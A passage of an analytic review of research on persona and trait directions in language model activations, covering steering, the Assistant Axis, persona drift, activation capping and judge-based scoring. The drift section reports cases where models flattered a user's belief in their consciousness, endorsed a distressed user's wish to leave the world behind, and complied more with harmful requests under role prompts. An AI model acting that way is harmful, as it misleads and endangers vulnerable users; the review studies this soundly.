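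Autoencoder features have not proved better than differences of means for steering a model. Heyman and Vandeputte cite results from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write about each of 500 concepts while staying fluent and relevant. On a scale from 0 to 2, autoencoder features scored 0.151 on the smaller model and 0.191 on the larger, differences of means scored 0.178 and 0.322, and ordinary prompts scored 0.731 and 1.075. AxBench took its concepts from autoencoder features, which might be expected to favour that method. However, most of the concepts aren't personality traits, so the ranking may not hold for traits.

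#### Single neurons

In each layer, a component called the MLP computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons. Each neuron has a fixed direction, which the layer scales by the neuron's value and adds to the residual stream. Changing a neuron's value is therefore another way to add a direction, but one learned in training rather than derived from a researcher's contrast.

The online *Neuron Persona Library* raised and then lowered the activation of 442,368 neurons, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. That number matches the neuron count of Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 12,288). In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Changing a single neuron can therefore alter what the model says it is. However, answering one question as another character doesn't show that the model has that character's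 traits, and a strong enough change might disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with the neuron's usual function.

#### Attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Izawa and colleagues looked for the heads that contribute most to six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who is always helpless.

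They first compared the persona direction at successive points in each model. It changed gradually in the early layers, sharply after the attention step in Qwen's layer 20 or Llama's layer 14, and little after that. They then split that step's output into each head's contribution and measured how closely each contribution matched the overall persona direction. In each model, three heads stood out for all six personas, and steering only those heads raised the judge's trait scores substantially.

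These layers fit well with those Chen and colleagues found by trial and error, since layer 20 in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama are at or soon after the point where the direction settles. The same heads carried very different personas, so they seem to carry character and style in general, with the particular trait depending on what passes through them. Izawa and colleagues argue that changing these heads damages the text less than changing the whole residual stream.

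### Steering that imitates a prompt

Telling a model to be sycophantic usually works better than adding a sycophancy direction. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to match the instruction's results by copying its effect on the activations. They had a model write a reply with the instruction in its prompt, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the instruction's effect.

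In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. The researchers therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × z

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets the direction z, the weights w and the number b so that the steered activations are as close as possible to the prompted ones. If z were (0.6, 0.8), α were 1 and λ were 3 at a token with the activation (2, 1), the result would again be (3.8, 3.4). At a token where λ is 0, the activation would not change.

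The table shows a judge's average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination on a scale of 0 to 100. Stronger steering raises these scores but makes the text less coherent, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the coherence that prompting achieved in each model.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
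| Trained to imitate, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to imitate, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A direction computed as a difference of means can be improved considerably. Training a better direction helped in all three models, and so did varying the steering strength from token to token. Steering every layer helped even more. When every layer was steered, varying the strength made little difference, and in Llama-3.2-3B a constant strength did slightly better.

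Steering and prompting can produce similar output through different internal processing. Constant steering made the activations at the layer where it was added less like the prompted ones than they were without steering. The resemblance improved in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects or redistributes the change. Steering all layers with varying strength matched the prompted activations much more closely. In a test on sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, its effect from layer 10 onwards was closer to the original prompt's effect than those of other prompts with the same meaning were.

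For several instructions about the format of a reply, training barely reduced the error in the imitation, and the researchers infer that a single direction cannot reproduce the effect of those prompts. A trait might also need more than one direction, in which case a steering experiment that uses only one would miss part of it.

### Scoring a trait from activations

Ma and colleagues use trait directions for measurement, as an alternative to questionnaires whose scores change with the wording. For each Big Five trait, they collect a model's replies under three kinds of prompt: one that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and one that is neutral. GPT-4.1-mini rates the first two sets from 0 to 100. The activations then show where the neutral replies lie between them:

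c = (neutral mean − low mean) · v / (v · v)

score = low rating + c × (high rating − low rating)

If the neutral mean is (2, 1), subtracting the disagreeable mean (1, −1) gives (1, 2). The dot product of (1, 2) and v = (3, 4) is 11, and v · v is 25, so c is 11/25 = 0.44. If the judge rated the disagreeable replies 10 and the agreeable ones 90, the model's agreeableness would be 10 + 0.44 × 80 = 45.2.

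The researchers repeated each measurement with ten sets of prompts. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new method's scores, which come from activations, had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across these sets, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for a judge's direct ratings of the model's replies. The new method's scores varied least for every trait in all three models tested (Qwen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct), though sometimes by a small margin. For Qwen's agreeableness, their standard deviation was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for direct ratings.

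Lower variance makes the score more reliable, but doesn't show that it measures extraversion. Qwen's average extraversion score was 42.9 from activations, 47.5 and 66.7 from the two questionnaires, and 58.8 from direct ratings. These scales need not match exactly, but the differences make it unclear which of the four, if any, describes the model best. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the new score predicts behaviour better than the others.

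Some of the stability comes from the calculation. The method limits c to between 0 and 1, so the score always stays between the two ratings, and averaging over many replies smooths out the remaining variation. The tests also differed in that the questionnaire test used reworded versions of the same items, while the activation test used different questions about the same trait.

The projection also leaves out any part of the activation that doesn't lie along the direction. In the example, the activation (−6, 7) is far from both means, but its projection is 2, the same as that of (2, 1), so both would score 45.2. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two extremes, and say they mainly claim lower variance, not a correct absolute score. Lower variance is enough for checking whether an update has changed a model, as long as the prompts and the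 judge stay the same.

### Why a readable direction may not cause the behaviour

A projection onto a trait direction can predict a model's answer even if the model doesn't use that direction to answer. Suppose a persona prompt moves the activation from (2, 1) to (3.4, 1.2). Its projection onto the trait direction (0.6, 0.8) rises from 2 to 3. Suppose also that the later layers base the answer only on the projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the trait direction. That projection rises from 1 to 2. Removing the trait direction changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2), but the projection that determines the answer is still 2. The trait projection and the answer changed together because the prompt affected both.

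Ghosh (2026) seems to have found such a case, reported in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. A truth probe is a direction that separates true statements from false ones in a model's activations. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, and they accepted between 41 and 89 per cent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with a baseline of 3 to 6 per cent. The probe readings for these statements also shifted towards "true".

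When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers fell by only 0 to 13 per cent. This suggests that the persona did not change the answers mainly by changing what the model represented as true, even though the probe readings alone were consistent with that explanation. Readings from a probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with light fine-tuning.

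Ghosh concludes that some other feature of the activations carries the persona's effect. That is plausible, but the model might also represent truth in several places, so that other copies remain after a few directions are removed. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect in these four model families but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. A related LessWrong post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a useful control that compares falsehoods people of the period believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. If the model accepts only the first kind, it is following the character's beliefs rather than just becoming more likely to agree.

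The experiment concerns factual claims, so it doesn't show that trait directions have equally little effect on what a model writes. Adding the directions that Chen and colleagues found changed what the models wrote, which is good evidence that those directions can affect behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a model relies on them without steering, because adding a direction can produce an effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

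Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction. If the later layers in the two-number example used only the first number, adding three units along (0.6, 0.8) would have the same effect as adding 1.8 units along (1, 0). To show that a model's caution in the card game depends on a particular direction, a researcher would also have to remove that direction and see whether the model became less cautious.

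## Long conversations and the default assistant persona

Questionnaires and card games require only a few replies from a model, but people often talk to one for much longer. When a model moves away from its starting persona during a conversation, researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early study, from 2024, in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B chatted with itself. The personas in that study came from the system prompt, and the model's attention to the prompt fell as the conversation grew. The default assistant persona comes mainly from training, so it might be more stable.

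Christina Lu and colleagues tested the stability of the default assistant persona in *The Assistant Axis*. They looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that separates the default assistant from other characters. They then tracked the projection of each model's activations onto that direction as conversations went on.

### A map of 275 characters

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and had each model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Different characters would answer these questions differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" The models also answered as themselves, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".

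The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge how fully each reply took on the role. A reply that never mentioned being an AI counted as full role-play. If the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's qualities, the reply counted as partial. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations of the full and partial replies separately, leaving out any category with fewer than ten replies. This produced between 377 and 463 averages per model.

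Each average contains thousands of numbers, so nobody can see how the characters differ just by reading them. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which they differ most. It subtracts the overall mean from every average, then finds the direction with the greatest spread, called the first component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on.

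Suppose, for example, that each persona is represented by two numbers, and that after the subtraction the consultant is at (3, 4), the ghost at (−3, −4), the teenager at (0.8, −0.6) and the swarm at (−0.8, 0.6). The consultant and the ghost are five units from the centre, in opposite directions along (0.6, 0.8). The other two are one unit from it, in opposite directions along (0.8, −0.6). The first component is therefore (0.6, 0.8), and it accounts for 50/52, or 96 per cent, of the variance. In real models, it took more components to cover 70 per cent of the variance: four in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

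### Why the main axis runs from consultants to ghosts

The first component was much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between models in where the roles fell on it. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was within 3 per cent of the full range from the professional end. On the next nine components, it was much nearer the middle.

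The choice of roles probably explains part of this result. The list includes many professions that a model plays in much the same way as it plays the assistant, and many fantastical characters who speak quite differently. These two groups together account for much of the spread, so a list of only professions might have given a different first component. The later components were less alike across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

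In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that the researchers also examined, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters. They therefore recommend computing the direction as a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the full role-play averages

In the three main models, this axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

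Steering along the axis changed the character a model adopted. The researchers chose 50 roles that models usually play while identifying as an AI. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. After moderate steering away from the assistant, it introduced itself as "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer". Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Very strong steering made the models speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

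### What is already there before instruction tuning

Lu and colleagues ran the tuned Gemma model's replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B to test whether pretraining had already produced this map. The average for each role was almost identical in the two models, and their first components had a cosine similarity of 0.93. The base model evidently distinguishes these characters in nearly the same way. But both models were processing the same text, so the comparison doesn't show that the base model would write like the assistant when generating its own text.

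A second experiment used the axis from tuned models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the models present the speaker more often as a therapist or consultant and less often as someone with a religious purpose. After "I would describe myself as", both models used more words such as "friendly" and "helpful". Gemma also mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

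The researchers conclude that the axis mostly inherits helpful human characters from pretraining text, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. Both experiments fit this conclusion, but the evidence is limited because it comes from base versions of only two models.

### Drift in simulated conversations

The researchers had three other language models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, take turns playing the user so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. They wrote five user profiles for each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional support and philosophical questions about AI. One profile was a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and another was a media artist who speculated about AI as a new form of knowledge. With 20 topics per profile, this gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The model under test had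 no system prompt.

At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of the replies and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. The models stayed within the assistant's usual range in coding and mostly in writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI, all three models moved towards the other end of the axis. The pattern held for all three simulated users.

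To see which messages led to low projections, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning. A regression using only the latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's projection, but just 10 per cent of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the assistant persona. Messages that disclosed distress, asked for a specific authorial voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience moved it away.

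These results are consistent with the model's replies changing because the user's messages change, which is a simpler explanation than the gradual slip with every turn that the word "drift" suggests. Some of the regression's success may come merely from distinguishing coding conversations from therapeutic ones. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of content by sending the same message at turn 2 and at turn 15.

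### Whether drift leads to harm

A model can move away from the assistant persona without becoming dangerous. The researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 openings, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value. Replies at the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Most of the variation remained unexplained by distance, and the role also mattered. The demon gave more harmful replies than the angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

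Some of the simulated conversations show how a model might cause harm without receiving a harmful request. One user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. The projection onto the axis fell during both conversations. The researchers set up these individual cases to explore worrying behaviour, so they don't show how often real users would see it.

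### Keeping activations above a floor

Ordinary steering also changes activations that are already close to the assistant. Lu and colleagues tried a conditional method called activation capping, which in this case sets a minimum:

h′ = h − min(h · u − τ, 0) × u

Here u is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. If the projection h · u is above the floor, the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same. If the projection is below the floor, the formula raises it to exactly τ.

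Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) points towards the assistant and the floor is 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, which is one unit too low. Capping adds one unit along the direction, so the activation becomes (2.6, 1.8), with a projection of 3. The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 5, which is above the floor, so capping doesn't change it.

Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped several neighbouring layers at every token. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in the replies they had used to map roles and traits. The average assistant reply has a projection close to this floor, so capping probably alters many ordinary replies slightly as well as those that have drifted.

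With these settings, the rate of harmful responses to adversarial role prompts fell by nearly 60 per cent. This reduction is relative, so a rate of 80 per cent would fall to a little over 32 per cent. Lu and colleagues did not measure it in long conversations. They report no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, they used the same tests to pick the best of many settings, so results on new tests could be less favourable. None of the four benchmarks measures how well a model writes fiction or plays a character, which capping seems more likely to impair.

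The evidence for long conversations comes from case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's belief that it was conscious, and Llama responded to signs of serious distress by suggesting that the user seek contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but a real user might have responded differently to the new replies.

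### How well the axis holds up elsewhere

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs (0.969). The method is therefore repeatable in English, at least in this model.

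The direction was less stable across languages. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 other languages and computed an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so sampling noise does not explain the low figure. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts and no human checked the translations, so translation errors could account for some of the differences.

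The results matter most for capping, because the default assistant's average projection in all 30 other languages was below the floor that suits English. Capping a model with the English setting would alter its normal behaviour in Spanish as well as in Swahili. The language used to derive the axis made less difference. When Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant, an axis from the language of the conversation raised harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

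A low projection may also be a sign that a model has changed without being the cause, so raising the projection won't necessarily undo the change. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the published axis to four adapted versions of Qwen3-32B, each with different social beliefs. All four had moved away from the assistant end. Capping limited that movement but did not affect how strongly the models endorsed their new beliefs. Ghosh found something similar for truth probes. The probes' readings changed with the persona, but the model's answers hardly depended on those readings.

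### Coding sessions that are not so steady

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding, but their conversations lasted at most 15 turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. Ding and colleagues copied one session at 12 points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?" For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

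After the filler, models tended to say they had no preferences. After the real coding session, they were more likely to name a language and praise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how assistant-like each reply was on a scale from 0 to 3. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the coding session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

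The size of the shift is uncertain because it depends on which model judges it. When five judge models rated replies from all 57 sessions, their average ratings differed even on its direction, though the judges broadly agreed on which models shifted more. The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly as the sessions went on, and sections of unrelated sessions produced a shift of about the same size. The models continued to identify themselves correctly. Ding and colleagues describe the result as a change in response style and do not claim that the underlying persona changed.

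Qwen3-32B showed the effect in all 57 sessions, although its projection had stayed in the assistant range during the shorter coding conversations. A model can apparently become freer with its opinions without moving far along the axis. Ding and colleagues also could not reproduce the change by steering along one axis. Developers who monitor only the projection might therefore miss a shift that users would notice. If they rely only on a judge instead, they might report a shift that another judge would not find.

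### How firmly the persona is held

In the version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region of activation space. The conversations support this for the three models tested, since ordinary messages were enough to move them away from that region. However, other experiments suggest that the assistant persona is hard to remove.

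Developers often use language models to play customers or students when testing other systems. These simulated users are often too cooperative, a problem called assistant bias. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused mathematics student. The model asked clarifying questions in 75 per cent of its messages but showed a misunderstanding in only 4 per cent. For real students, the figures were 37 and 22 per cent.

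Jeong and colleagues looked for this habit in the activations by asking the model to reflect on 720 dialogues, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They took the difference between the mean activations as a "user" direction. It pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, such as cooperative and rational, though only modestly. In conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the model's projection onto the user direction fell as the conversation went on, with all four of the prompts used to describe the user. Steering along the direction made the student's messages more realistic in style, but strong steering raised the share containing mistakes to 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for real students.

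A model playing a character may keep part of its assistant persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B answering as itself, playing four characters (including a janitor and a dog), and writing a story. Features that brought out assistant-like behaviour stayed partly active when the model played a character, but were absent in the later layers when it wrote about one. This finding is suggestive at best, because very few such features passed the researchers' filters, and only two did at the latest layer they examined. They also found features associated with immersed, theatrical writing that sometimes became active in the default assistant when a user expressed strong emotion. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. The researchers think this change may be a counterpart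 of drift along the Assistant Axis.

The Neuron Persona Library seems to suggest the opposite, since changing one neuron sometimes led Qwen3-8B to claim a non-AI identity, but the changes were large. When neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised, for example, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." The procedure began by adding a vector 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, and used shorter vectors only if the reply was incoherent. Even so, only 3.9 per cent of the replies claimed another identity, and about as many went off topic.

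Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human checked the labels. The library's makers reran 580 clear cases under three technical setups, and 536 gave the same result, so the other identities are mostly repeatable. Shifting the model's activations equally far in random directions would help show whether these identities depend on the particular neurons.

Jeong's simulated users moved back towards the assistant persona as their conversations went on, while Lu's models moved away from it when they discussed feelings or consciousness. Both results may arise because the persona depends on the kind of text the conversation calls for. Working through a task would favour assistant-like writing even when the model is playing the customer, while an intimate or mystical exchange would favour other kinds of writing. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a role prompt moved Qwen far from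 the assistant persona, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back.

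## Steering experiments scored on trait expression

Pushing a model along the Assistant Axis changes its whole character, but making a tutor more patient or a companion less flattering requires changing one trait and leaving the rest alone. To test whether steering can do this, most researchers add a trait direction to the model's activations while it answers questions, then score the answers for the trait. Some use the steered model's ratings of itself on a questionnaire, and others have a judge model rate its replies.

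### How a judge scores a reply

*PERSONA* (Feng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) turns questionnaire items into everyday situations. In one, the model has an important job interview the next morning and has to explain how it would prepare. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the reply and the name of a trait, and returns a score from 1 to 5. Its instructions are to consider the reasoning, values, priorities and behavioural tendencies in the reply.

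Steering could raise a model's dependability score by changing its vocabulary without making its plans any better. Suppose one reply to the interview question reads, "I'm a meticulous planner and leave nothing to chance", while another lists an alarm, a bus timetable and a clean shirt. Only the second contains a plan, but a judge might rate both as highly dependable, or even prefer the first, because the trait's definition mentions planning and attention to detail.

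The way researchers find directions adds to this risk. *PERSONA* uses Chen and colleagues' automated method, in which one language model writes both the contrasting prompts and the judge's scoring guide. If the prompts make the target model talk about being organised, the direction will partly encode that talk, and the scoring guide may reward it.

In one of the paper's examples, steering changes the model's tone but not its decision. The model plays Marcus Johnson, an overworked food-truck owner invited to a local association's weekly meetings. Without steering, he replies that joining sounds great but that he has customers waiting and must first manage his time better. With steering, he begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains that he is swamped. The second reply sounds much more overwhelmed, as intended, but he puts off joining in both.

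Feng and colleagues compared the judge with three human experts, who rated 200 replies without knowing how strongly the model had been steered. For each trait, the judge's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.88 to 0.94. Each set of replies ranged from negative to strong positive steering, so much of this agreement may come from replies that were very different and easy to tell apart. The experts also used the same scoring guide as the judge and saw only the text. Their ratings are good evidence that the judge rates replies much as people do, but they can't show whether the model would act on what it wrote. A more direct test of the judge would use replies that contain the trait's vocabulary but make the opposite choice.

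### Scaling, adding and subtracting directions

*PERSONA* uses ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait. Feng and colleagues added five of them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations with different steering coefficients. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores for trait expression, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Direction | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
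| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering could increase or decrease how inventive and outgoing the model was. The model was already so dependable that steering could only make it less dependable, and it hardly became self-interested at any steering strength. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training.

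They also combined directions and scored the replies to the adapted questionnaire. Adding the outgoing and compassionate directions together raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate direction from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

The paper's best-known result comes from PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions per Big Five trait on everyday situations. GPT-4o rated Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies from 1 to 5, and Feng and colleagues added the scores for the two ends of each trait, so the maximum is 10.

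| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 |
| *PERSONA* directions | 9.60 |
| Prompt with a description of the trait | 9.43 |
| Changing selected neurons | 9.43 |
| Prompt with a single adjective | 8.39 |
| Earlier activation-addition method | 8.20 |

These scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room to distinguish the best methods. The paper treats fine-tuning as the upper bound, but steering scored higher on openness (9.81 against 9.66) and neuroticism (9.79 against 9.42). The tie is good evidence that steering can make this model's replies sound strongly like either end of a trait, but weaker evidence that steering and fine-tuning have the same effect.

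Steering also scored close to the longer prompt. It was 0.60 higher on openness and 0.25 higher on neuroticism, and the two were within 0.02 on the remaining traits. This advantage depended on using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the contrasting prompts used to find the directions. When Qwen2.5 models wrote them, the steering score fell to between 8.93 and 9.28, below the longer prompt's. The very low score for the single-adjective prompt needs checking because the paper's labels are inconsistent. An appendix gives the "simple prompt" a combined neuroticism score of 9.54, which the main results assign to the longer prompt.

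Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts beat steering by a much larger margin when they compared the methods at equal coherence. The *PERSONA* comparison does not hold coherence equal and uses different traits, so the two results needn't conflict. A developer who can write a paragraph describing the desired personality may gain little from steering, at least on this benchmark.

Results for one trait can also differ greatly between tests. Qwen reached only 20.8 out of 100 for self-interest, but Llama scored 4.75 out of 5 for the corresponding PersonalityBench trait, "antagonistic". The paper attributes the first result to resistance from safety training and the second to steering overcoming that resistance. The model, questions and judge all differed between the tests, so either explanation could be wrong.

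### When raising one trait changes another

Feng and colleagues describe their directions as approximately orthogonal, meaning nearly perpendicular. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of c, steering by α units along one moves the activation's projection on the other by:

change in the other projection = α × c

Suppose the nervous direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the careless direction is (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Adding five units of the nervous direction moves the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The nervous projection rises from 2 to 7, as intended, but the careless projection also rises, from 2 to 5.

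A researcher can prevent this by removing the part of the nervous direction that lies along the careless one. That leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to unit length. Adding five units of this direction moves the activation to (2, 6), so the careless projection stays at 2. The nervous projection rises only to 6, because the removed part would also have raised it.

In *PERSONA*, the nervous and careless directions have a cosine similarity of 0.60. The similarity is even higher for outgoing and careless (0.64) and for calm and dependable (0.75). These values are large for directions that the paper calls approximately orthogonal. The paper suggests that the overlaps reflect associations in the training text, such as descriptions of anxious people as inattentive.

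The effect on the replies was smaller than the overlap might suggest. Strong steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. Feng and colleagues also held the extraversion coefficient at 1 and varied the agreeableness coefficient from −1 to 2. The agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score changed by only about two points. This is good evidence that a developer can adjust those two traits separately in Qwen2.5-7B, but it covers only one of the many possible pairs of traits.

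Other researchers have found more dependence between traits. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report that the Big Five directions lie in a shared low-rank subspace, so a few dimensions contain most of what distinguishes them. Five perpendicular directions need five dimensions, so directions that fit into fewer must overlap. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, a 2026 paper by Pranav Bhandari, Usman Naseem and Mehwish Nasim, also found the directions to be geometrically dependent, according to Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* also found that making the directions independent did not guarantee independent effects on behaviour. This is plausible because later layers do not process each direction separately.

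The method used to find trait directions affects how much they overlap, even within one model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used regression to predict trait scores from activations and found nearly perpendicular directions for different traits. When they instead looked for the directions along which the same kind of activations varied most, the directions for different traits tended to align.

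*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) tries to reduce interference by finding the directions one after another. Each new direction comes from activations already shifted by the earlier ones, as they will be when all the sliders are used together. Without this step, the method was much less successful at setting several traits at once, which suggests that interference was an obstacle.

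### Directions for joint targets

Zai and colleagues asked whether a direction for two tendencies is the sum of their separate directions. They used eight "cognitive functions" from Carl Jung's theory of types, including introverted thinking (checking ideas for logical consistency) and extroverted intuition (exploring possibilities), both of which a good brainstorming assistant might need. They acknowledge that the theory lacks the support the Big Five have, and use the functions only as convenient labels.

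Llama-3.1-70B first wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. The three target models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, then played the characters and answered a questionnaire. For each function, the researchers subtracted the mean activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and found a new direction in the same way. They then looked for the best fit of the form:

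joint direction = w₁ × first direction + w₂ × second direction + remainder

When a combination of the single directions was fitted to a joint direction of length 1, the remainder had an average length of 0.38 in Llama, 0.35 in Qwen and 0.19 in Gemma. Fitting directions for unrelated functions instead left 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38. Zai and colleagues conclude that the single directions capture part of the joint one but leave a substantial remainder. However, a remainder of 0.38 means that the fit accounts for about 86 per cent of the joint direction's squared length. Some of that may be automatic, because the characters with the highest combined scores probably include some of those with the highest single scores. The researchers did not test whether steering with the fitted combination has the same effect as steering with the joint direction.

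In the steering test, the steered models answered the questionnaire without a character to play. All eight scores moved in all three models, but mostly downwards. No score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level, whereas extroverted feeling in Llama fell from 81.6 to 39.7. The high starting scores explain part of this difference.

The scoring formula suggests another explanation. It combines the average rating on items that favour a function (P) with the average on items that count against it (N):

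score = 100 × (0.7P + 0.3(6 − N) − 1) / 4

A model that picks ratings at random averages 3 on both sets and scores about 50. Most unsteered scores were between 70 and 90, so disrupting a model's answers would lower its score even if its tendencies stayed the same. The lowest score for each of eight functions in three models was below 50 in only five of 24 cases. The researchers discarded settings where a model completed fewer than 80 per cent of its answer sheets, but a complete sheet can still contain random ratings. A preference for large numbers would also affect the score, because answering 5 throughout gives 70 and answering 1 throughout gives 30.

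### Reading a trait better than steering it

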